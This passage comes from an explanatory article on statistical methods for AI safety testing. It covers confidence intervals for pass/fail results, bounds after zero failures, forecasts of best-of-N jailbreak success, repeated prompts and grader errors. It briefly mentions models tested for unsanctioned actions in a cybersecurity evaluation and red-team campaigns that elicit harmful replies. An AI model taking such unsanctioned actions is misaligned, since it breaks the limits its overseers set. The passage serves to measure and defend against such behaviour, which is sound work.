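With 15 trials, the Wald interval's average coverage was only 69%, and with 100 trials it was still 91%. Most of this shortfall comes from extreme rates. A model with an underlying rate of 98% passes all 15 trials about 74% of the time, and each time the Wald interval is a single point at 100%. Using a larger multiplier from Student's *t* distribution, a common adjustment for small samples, raised the overall average by only about one percentage point, because the estimated standard error is zero when every trial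 passes, so a larger multiplier doesn't widen the interval.

Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks, treating the full benchmark score as the underlying rate. The Wilson interval contained that rate about 96% of the time at every sample size from 15 to 100 trials. He recommends it for pass/fail data "from n = 10 to 100", and evalstats uses it for larger tests too. The Jeffreys interval did about equally well, but he chose Wilson mainly to keep the software's methods non-Bayesian.

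### When the simple formula is good enough

The best-known earlier advice for AI evaluators was to use the simple formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing a standard error from the central limit theorem, printing it in brackets beneath the score, and taking 1.96 standard errors either side as the 95% interval. For pass/fail data, this is the Wald interval. The theorem states that the average of many independent results is approximately normal, however the individual results are distributed. Miller, who works at Anthropic, considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases because the theorem covers any test with "a large number of questions".

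He does not say how large, but his examples range from 164 questions to 9,622. For a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, the Wald and Wilson limits agree to within a tenth of a point. For a score of about 84% on 164 questions, the Wilson limits are about 0.8 points lower, which would rarely change a decision. Developers still build on his methods for benchmarks of this size. For example, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements them and discusses benchmarks of a few thousand items.

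Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of items but object to using it below a few hundred. They give no exact cutoff because the number needed depends on the case. In a safety test, it depends heavily on how many failures the tester can expect. A model with an underlying pass rate of 99.8% will fail about twice in 1,000 trials on average, but it has a 14% chance of not failing at all. The Wald interval then shrinks to zero width, just as it does after 20 trials without a failure. Since the Wilson interval is as good in large tests and much better in small ones, a tester with pass/fail data can use it every time. Miller's formula is still useful for scores that allow partial credit, which the Wilson interval can't handle.

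Miller notes that Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, has a built-in function that computes the standard error using the central limit theorem. For a 20-trial test with no failures, the function returns a standard error of zero, which testers should not report as the uncertainty.

### Whether ten trials are too few for an interval

evalstats gives no statistics at all for fewer than 15 trials. Arawjo explains that he needed a cutoff below which the software would make no guarantees, and that his simulations only loosely informed the choice. He gives two reasons for the number. At 15 items it is hardest to keep false alarms at the intended rate without losing power. And a technique in evalstats that uses a small set of human grades to correct the scores of an AI grader can perform poorly when there are very few human grades.

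Neither reason applies to an interval around one pass rate when the tester trusts the grading, because the first concerns tests for a difference and the second concerns grader errors. Arawjo himself recommends the Wilson interval starting at ten trials, and the binomial probabilities support him. With 10 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is 97% at an underlying rate of 80%, 93% at 90%, and 91% at 95%. This is less even than a tester would like, but far better than the Wald interval's coverage, which is 89% at an underlying rate of 80% and much worse near 100%.

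For 8 passes out of 10, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%, so the model might fail about half of such prompts or only one in seventeen. This interval is too wide to settle many questions, but it is valid. If the software doesn't show it, the tester will probably report "80%" alone, which is more misleading. Ten prompts may well be a poor sample of the requests that matter, and Arawjo makes a similar point about very small tests. But no interval would correct for a poor sample, and fifteen prompts could have the same problem.

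### Guaranteed or average coverage

Clopper-Pearson is the only method in the table whose coverage never falls below 95%. This is mathematically guaranteed for every underlying rate and any number of independent trials. However, its intervals are wider than Wilson's, by about 10% on average in Arawjo's simulations. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average over the possible rates, but below 95% for some rates and above it for others.

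Coverage is lowest when the underlying pass rate is very close to 0 or 100%. With 10 trials, the Wilson interval for 9 passes ends at 98.2%. If the underlying rate is just above that, any test with at least one failure gives an interval that misses it, so coverage is about 83%. Running more trials moves this low point closer to 100% but does not remove it. With 20 trials, it is just above 99.1%.

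When the Wilson interval misses an underlying rate near 100%, it lies too low and makes a very safe model look worse than it is. A lower limit above the underlying rate is more dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is, but for high pass rates this happens only slightly more often than intended. For example, 18 passes out of 20 give a lower limit of 69.9%. A model with an underlying rate just below that passes 18 or more out of 20 about 3.5% of the time, compared with the 2.5% that a 95% interval should allow at each end.

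Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval to Clopper-Pearson. That is sensible for describing a result, because Clopper-Pearson's extra width makes small tests look less informative than they are. Its guarantee is worth the extra width when a decision depends on one of the limits. If a company promises to release a model only when the lower limit is above 80%, an outside reviewer may reasonably want a method whose error rate can't exceed the stated figure, whatever the true pass rate is. The company should choose the method before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one puts the limit on the convenient side of 80%.

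### How much the prior matters

Bowyer and colleagues point out that the Clopper-Pearson limits, like the Bayesian ones, come from beta distributions, but without the extra pass and failure that the uniform prior adds. For 18 out of 20, the lower limit comes from Beta(18, 3), which has one fewer pass than the Bayesian Beta(19, 3), and the upper limit comes from Beta(19, 2), which has one fewer failure. The Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore wider than the Bayesian one.

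With few trials, the one extra pass and one extra failure that a uniform prior adds have a noticeable effect. After 9 passes out of 10, the average of the Bayesian distribution is 83.3% with the uniform prior and 86.4% with the Jeffreys prior. After 90 out of 100, the averages are 89.2% and 89.6%. A uniform prior also gives the same probability to a pass rate between 0 and 10% as to one between 90% and 100%, which few testers would believe about a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

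A tester could instead use a prior based on earlier results, which would narrow the interval. Bowyer and colleagues advise caution because such information is often unreliable and the choice of prior can be arbitrary. The risk is greatest when the test is meant to detect a change, because the earlier results can mask most of a drop. Suppose the old version of a model passed 90 of 100 trials, and the tester adds those counts to the uniform prior before testing the new version. If the new version passes 15 of 20 trials, the mean of the resulting distribution is 87%, compared with 73% with the uniform prior alone.

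## What zero failures, or one failure, shows

When a model passes all 20 trials of a safety test, its observed failure rate is zero, but its underlying failure rate may be higher. A model that fails 5% of the time still has about a 36% chance of passing all 20 independent trials. Testers who report zero failures should therefore also report an upper bound, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible.

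### The exact bound and the rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as the failure rate rises. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 trials fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The tester can report "0 failures in 20 trials, compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% (one-sided 95% confidence)".

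Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this as the "rule of three" in their 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 20 trials, the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. For small samples, Browne suggests 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, which gives 13.8% for 20 trials.

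| Trials, no failures | Exact bound, one-sided | Rule of three | Exact bound, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.62% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.22% |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.1% | 0.123% |

*Highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence.*

The last column comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and so replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula. After zero failures the lower limit is zero, which cannot be above the true failure rate, so the 2.5% reserved for that end goes unused. The one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the upper end, because the tester wants to know how high the failure rate could be. Either method is acceptable, but the tester has to say which one they used, because 20 passes out of 20 give an upper limit of 14% with the one-sided bound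 and 17% with Clopper-Pearson.

The same problem arises in surgery when no patient has yet had a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch and colleagues therefore considered it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend the technique on the basis of a single study.

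AI results with no failures can be equally weak evidence. In the AISI cybersecurity test described earlier, five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs in total, about nine each. A model with no failures in nine runs could still have a failure rate of up to 28%.

### Why an upper bound is a poor estimate

The upper bound is the worst rate compatible with the data, so it is misleading as a best guess. Suppose one model has no failures in 20 trials and another has one failure in 100. Their one-sided upper bounds are 13.9% and 4.7%. Ranking the models by upper bound would put the one with no failures last, only because it had fewer trials.

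Combining bounds compounds their pessimism. If a model has no failures in 20 trials in each of ten categories of harm, the average of the ten bounds is 13.9%, but the bound from all 200 trials together is 1.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this problem with rule-of-three figures, and warns that using them to compare treatments can produce incoherent assessments.

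A Bayesian tester can give an estimate as well as a bound, but after a clean result the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With 20 passes out of 20, the uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 4.5% and a 95% upper bound of 13%. The Jeffreys prior gives 2.4% and 9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put what they know into the prior, since supposedly neutral priors conflict. That is good advice for someone making their own decision, but readers of a published safety claim may not share the developer's prior. The exact bound lets them start from the data alone.

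### How much a clean result should change a belief

Another way to judge a result with no failures is by how well it distinguishes a dangerous failure rate from a tolerable one. Kaur (2026) applies this approach to AI safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's research group. Kaur claims no new mathematics.

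Kaur starts with two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one, which in most of the examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = ( (1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate) )ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means it is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

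AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 items. If the elevated failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a model passes all 520 with probability 59.4% at the elevated rate and 77.1% at the acceptable rate. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so after 520 passes, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one only from 50% to about 44%.

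Setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate hardly affects this conclusion. Even with an acceptable rate of zero, the ratio would be 0.59. But if the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.07, which cuts the odds of the elevated rate about fourteenfold.

Kaur also calculates false certification, the chance that a model with the elevated failure rate shows no failures in the test. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts if the failure rate is 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%, and 2,995 prompts if it is 0.1%. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer for the 1% rate (3 divided by 1% is 300). Seven of the eight public test sets in Kaur's audit have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, too few for the 0.1% rate.

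The 299-prompt standard protects against accepting a bad model, but it also often rejects tolerable ones. A model with an underlying failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 299 prompts only about 22% of the time. A company that considered that rate acceptable but required zero failures would reject most models that had it.

A fixed testing budget limits how far a clean result can shift the odds. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift them. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half of that. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

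A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones would help more than a larger test. Suppose a team of experts, given a full campaign of attempts, would get the unwanted behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe against acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that when the elevated rate is 0.1%. If the experts would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign gives a ratio of only 0.67. These percentages are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure the 90% figure on a model known to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, because the experts adapt each attempt to the last.

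### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

All these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to such prompts in similar ways. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and the model's underlying failure rate is 1%. If the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.5%. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the chance rises to about 2.6% (assuming each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution). If all ten prompts from a template always got the same verdict, the chance would be 59%, because the test would in effect contain only 52 trials. The 299 prompts calculated earlier are therefore a minimum, since that calculation assumes independence.

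The calculation also assumes that the tester sets the scoring rule before the test. In a 299-prompt test, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of no failures and a 15% chance of exactly one. If the tester can reclassify a single failure as a borderline pass, the chance of false certification rises from 5% to 20%.

Setting a stricter grading rule before the test can make a result of zero failures more informative. If the grader counts partial answers as failures, the failure rate goes up, and a test of feasible size has a better chance of detecting an elevated rate. Kaur points out that this can let a benchmark measure a category of harm that it otherwise couldn't. But zero failures is then evidence about partial and full answers combined. It also limits how high the rate of full answers could plausibly be, but it separates dangerous models from tolerable ones only if models that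 give more full answers also give more partial ones.

Neither assumption concerns the choice of prompts. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user prompts and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The real prompts came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent actual attacks.

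### What one failure adds

One genuine failure proves that the model can produce the unwanted behaviour under the test conditions. If a developer claims that the model never does this, the claim is false, however many other trials passed. No number of passes can prove such a claim, since even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%.

The failure has to be genuine, though, and when real failures are very rare, even a tiny grading error rate matters. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 people, for a condition that affects 1 in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is truly zero, anyone who tests positive has the condition. If it is 1 in 13,000, the probability that they have it is only 4.9%. AI testers have an advantage over doctors because they can usually check the transcript for the unwanted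 behaviour. Rerunning the prompt is less conclusive, because if it produces the behaviour 10% of the time, ten reruns will all pass about 35% of the time.

A single failure only loosely constrains the failure rate. For 1 failure in 20 trials, the observed rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 24% by the Wilson method and 0.1% to 25% by the Clopper-Pearson method. The chance of exactly one failure in 20 trials is 38% if the underlying rate is 5%, but it is still 17% if the rate is 1% and 6% if the rate is 20%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 21.6%, compared with 13.9% for zero failures in 20 trials. In larger tests, the upper bound after one failure in n trials is about 4.7/n, which is the counterpart to the rule of three for zero failures.

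Whether one failure suggests a higher failure rate depends on how many failures the tester should have expected. In 520 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate fails about five times on average, so a single failure is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%. The likelihood ratio, higher rate to lower, is 0.15. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so the failure is weak evidence for the higher rate. Kaur writes in the abstract that, above a certain rate, a clean result outweighs "a single reproduced failure". When the rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, the clean one more strongly. A single failure still proves that the behaviour can occur, even when it favours the lower rate.

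### Predicting many attempts from a few

A tester may make 100 attempts per prompt when a determined attacker could make 1,000. How often the attacker would succeed depends on how the chance of success varies between prompts, as the earlier comparison of single and repeated attempts showed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate that variation with a method called SABER. They assume that each prompt has its own fixed probability of success per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β.

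Under this assumption, the share of prompts that resist all *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when *N* is large. The tester makes *n* attempts on every prompt, fits α and β to the numbers of successes, and projects forward from the share that has resisted so far:

share resisting *N* attempts = share resisting *n* attempts × (n/N)^α

If 40% of prompts have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted share still resisting after 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 20%. The share of prompts on which the attacker has succeeded at least once would rise from 60% to 80%. A small α means that many prompts have a success probability close to zero, so the rise is slow.

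Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and grader. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used 100 of them to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The 12 errors in the paper's results table average 1.66 percentage points, though its introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which put each request's observed rate into the formula for repeated attempts, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, which is the mistake the rule of three guards against.

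Nine of the 12 SABER predictions were too low, the worst by about 6 points, so the errors mostly made the models look safer than they were. The forecast depends on prompts whose success probability is too small for the test to measure. A prompt with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt will fail on all 100 attempts 99% of the time, and then it looks the same as one that never succeeds. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The beta distribution assumes that every prompt succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for prompts that never do, but 100 attempts can't show how many of those there are. The beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations.

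Such a forecast can be far off. For Claude Opus 4.5, a beta distribution fitted to the first two figures given earlier (4.7% success in one attempt and 33.6% within 10) predicts about 85% success within 100 attempts. The observed figure was 63%, perhaps because the attacker could not achieve some goals at all.

A developer may instead want to know what will happen when users send far more prompts than the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when the probability is tiny. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls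 in a straight line as the score rises. The study fits that line to the ten scores and extends it to estimate the highest probability among, say, 90,000 prompts.

In tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The mean error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 (2.4) for a log-normal model fitted to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

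Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which software can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The mean error was only 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.5.

The forecast assumes that the straight line holds for prompts nobody has tested. Ten scores determine the line's slope, so a different set of test prompts can change the forecast considerably. The test may also be too small to have reached the part of the tail where the line holds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but have not verified it at that scale. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same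 source, which would no longer be true if an attacker adapted to the model.

Neither method is much use when all 20 trials pass. The beta model, fitted to a test with no failures, sets every prompt's probability of producing a failure to zero, so it predicts no failures for any number of attempts. The extreme-value method needs measured probabilities for at least ten prompts. A tester who has only the 20 verdicts can still apply the upper bound to future use. The test has not ruled out a failure rate of 13.9%, which would produce about 139 failures in 1,000 similar requests.

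## Allowing for repeated prompts and grading errors

The intervals calculated so far assume that every trial is independent and that the grader is always right. Many tests meet neither condition. Testers with few prompts often send each one several times, and the grader is usually another language model, which can make mistakes. Repeated prompts make a simple interval too narrow, and grading errors can centre it on the wrong rate.

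### Why ten prompts run ten times are not 100 trials

Suppose a tester runs ten prompts ten times each and the model passes 80 of the 100 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 71% to 87%. But a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so a repeat is less informative than a new prompt. That interval is therefore probably too narrow for a claim about prompts of that kind, rather than about these ten alone.

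The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike repeated trials are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ICC = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

At an ICC of 0, every prompt has the same underlying pass rate, so repeating a prompt is as informative as adding a new one. At an ICC of 1, each prompt either always passes or always fails, so repeats add no information.

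Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the overall pass rate for *n* prompts run *m* times each:

variance = between-prompt variance / n + within-prompt variance / (n × m)

Dividing this by the variance that *n* × *m* independent trials would have gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective number of trials is the actual number divided by the design effect. With ten trials per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 100 trials provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Using 18 trials in the Wilson formula gives a wider interval, about 57% to 92%. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion, and they have to allow for it in funnel plots and control charts too.

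At an ICC of 0.5, ten prompts give no more information about the pass rate than 20 independent trials would (10 divided by 0.5), even if the tester runs each prompt a thousand times.

The tester can estimate the ICC from the results. In the earlier example of 20 prompts run ten times each, the model always passed 14 prompts, passed 4 half the time and never passed the other 2. The variance of the 20 pass rates is 0.116, and the average variance within a prompt is 0.056. Some of the spread between prompts is due to chance, because each rate comes from ten trials. Subtracting 0.056/10 to allow for this leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.110. The ICC is then 0.110/(0.110 + 0.056), or about two thirds. The design effect is about 7, so the 200 trials give about as much information as 29 independent trials.

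### Correlations measured in real tests

Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com measured the ICC for agents on two benchmarks, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, which consists of assistant tasks that often require tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and difficulty level. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. An ICC of 0.5 is therefore realistic for agents, although these benchmarks scored whether answers were correct, and the ICC may differ on a safety test.

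Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as a sign of reliability because the agent does much the same thing each time it gets a question. That consistency is useful to someone deploying the agent, but it also means that repeats add little information about questions outside the test. They overlook this when they recommend a standard error that counts every run as independent. With 50 questions run 64 times each and an ICC in the FRAMES range, the 3,200 trials give only as much information about similar questions as 70 to 99 independent trials. The recommended standard error would then be about six times too small for a claim about those questions.

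Replies to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than replies to the same number of separate questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on mixtures of good and harmful advice, then measured how their behaviour changed. Two of the three question sets had 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. The correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 180 replies could provide as little information as 60 independent ones. Kaplan therefore computes intervals by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Kaplan also points out that an influential eight-question test of misaligned behaviour has only eight independent units, however many replies the researchers collect.

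### When to repeat a prompt and when to write a new one

If the total number of trials is fixed, the within-prompt part of the variance is the same however the tester divides the trials among prompts. The between-prompt part shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The table shows how many independent trials 100 trials are equivalent to under four designs, at the lowest and highest ICCs measured on GAIA and at an ICC of 0.5.

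| Design | ICC 0.30 | ICC 0.50 | ICC 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 10 trials each | 27 | 18 | 13 |
| 20 prompts, 5 trials each | 45 | 33 | 24 |
| 50 prompts, 2 trials each | 77 | 67 | 56 |
| 100 prompts, 1 trial each | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Effective number of trials for a claim about prompts of the same kind.*

When new prompts are easy to write, the tester should use each one once or twice. Repeats make sense when the claim is about a fixed list of prompts, when a new task takes an expert days to build, or when the tester needs to measure the intraclass correlation (ICC). They can also be very useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

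*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variation in evaluation scores into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. If two models score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions, and each model always repeats its own answers, rerunning the test will produce the same gap every time. But the standard deviation of each score over new sets of questions would be about 5, so the gap is weak evidence that one model is better.

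When two models answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels in the comparison, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Wang measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than the remaining data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant when Wang used one answer per problem and ignored the pairing. Pairing the results or averaging repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

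These tests all measured whether answers were correct, and Wang did not adjust for related questions. A safety patch may also fix some kinds of prompt but not others, in which case less of the data noise would cancel. Lowering the temperature does not replace averaging. On one programming benchmark, most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

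Published intervals often count only the variation between reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose leaderboard uses such intervals. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises readers to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on uncertainty.

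### Computing an interval from repeated prompts

The simplest way to allow for repeated prompts is to treat each prompt's pass rate as one data point, which gave a standard error of 7.6 points in the earlier 20-prompt example. This works well when every prompt has the same number of trials and there are enough prompts to estimate how much their pass rates vary.

Clustered standard errors also handle groups of unequal size. A cluster is any set of trials that are likely to agree, such as all replies to one prompt or all prompts written from one template. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of trials in the same cluster:

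clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) over all ordered pairs in the same cluster

Here *N* is the total number of trials, each *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *ȳ* is the overall pass rate. When two trials in a cluster have the same result, the product of their deviations from *ȳ* is positive, which increases the variance. For the 20-prompt example, the clustered standard error is 7.4 points, close to the standard error from averaging by prompt.

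Miller recommends this adjustment for AI evaluations, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it isn't enough when there are few data. In their simulated tests, where each cluster had its own pass rate, the clustered intervals contained the underlying rate too rarely. The method estimates the variation between clusters from only a handful of them, then relies on the normal approximation. Like the simple formula, it gives a standard error of zero when every trial passes.

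In the same simulations, only a Bayesian model based on the beta-binomial distribution had the right coverage at every sample size. It gives each prompt its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration *d*. A large *d* means that the prompts have similar pass rates, and the ICC equals 1/(1 + d). The software draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and *d* from their priors and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. The middle 95% of the weighted θ values is the credible interval. These simulations, like the simpler ones, favoured the Bayesian method because the data came from its own model and priors, but it is still the best supported of these methods for ten or twenty prompts.

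If all 100 trials of ten prompts pass, the data don't show whether the prompts differ in pass rate, so the tester has to take an intraclass correlation (ICC) from a similar test or a prior. With an ICC of 0.5 and beta-distributed pass rates, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. It would be 3% for 100 independent trials and 26% for ten.

Keller and colleagues, in the NIST report described earlier, propose generalized linear mixed models. A simple version, for one model, is

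log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) = overall level + effect of prompt i

where pᵢ is the pass rate on prompt *i* and the prompt effects come from a normal distribution. Fitting it gives an overall rate, an estimate of each prompt's difficulty, and a division of the variance into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. In NIST's tests of language models, this approach produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

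The variance split can differ even when average scores are similar. The models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Their results on any one problem were more consistent in the table set, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. Repeats would therefore add less information on the table problems.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which the analyst can partly check against the data. Arawjo notes that statistical models of this kind are hard to fit to small samples, so a tester with ten prompts and one AI model will get more from the simpler methods.

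### How much depends on the choice of grader

For his main result, Messing took 141 replies from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three language models grade them repeatedly with several wordings of the grading instructions. He estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance of the overall safety score.

Differences in average strictness between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreements between graders over particular replies added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the instructions added 12.4%. Differences between the replies themselves contributed only 20.8%. In this test and in one on political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

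Repeating the grading did little to reduce the standard error. Using three graders and three wordings once each cut it by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Adding more items can make the stated confidence less accurate. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the coverage of simple 95% intervals from one grader and one wording fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons. The intervals had narrowed around that grader's result, which differed from the average across graders.

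Messing had only three graders, too few to estimate precisely how much graders vary in general. His corrected intervals also allow for a switch to new graders, and he acknowledges they are too wide for a tester who will always use the same panel. The intervals show how far a safety score might move if another laboratory repeated the test with a different grader, but not which grader is right.

### How grading errors change the reported rate

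Measuring correctness requires trusted labels, usually from people. Two figures describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and specificity is the share of real passes that it marks as passes. Together with the underlying failure rate, they determine the rate that the grader will report on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

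Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5%, and its grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes. In 1,000 trials, the grader will on average flag 45 of the 50 real failures and 47.5 of the 950 passes. The measured failure rate is then 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and about half of the flags are wrong.

Now suppose that a new version of the model fails as often but answers in a different style, perhaps adding background information before it refuses. If the grader wrongly marks 10% of its passing answers as failures, the reported failure rate rises to 4.5% + 9.5%, or 14%. The tester sees an increase of almost five points although only the style has changed. If the style had stayed the same and the true failure rate had doubled to 10%, the reported rate would have been 13.5%. The tester can't distinguish a harmless change of style from a doubling of real failures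 using the reported rates alone, and running more trials would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A tester who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the old version of the model, it gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5%. For the new version, it gives 5% only if the tester uses the new specificity of 90%. With the old specificity, it gives 10.6%, a false increase that would look like a corrected result.

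In Kaplan's study, a language model graded medical advice as harmful or safe. When checked on 200 questions with known answers, it labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of the harmful answers harmful. It labelled one fine-tuned model's advice harmful on 54% of questions. Kaplan says only that such figures are underestimates. Correcting for the missed answers would raise the 54% to 0.54/0.77, or about 70%, assuming that the grader misses the same share of this model's harmful answers as it did of the known ones.

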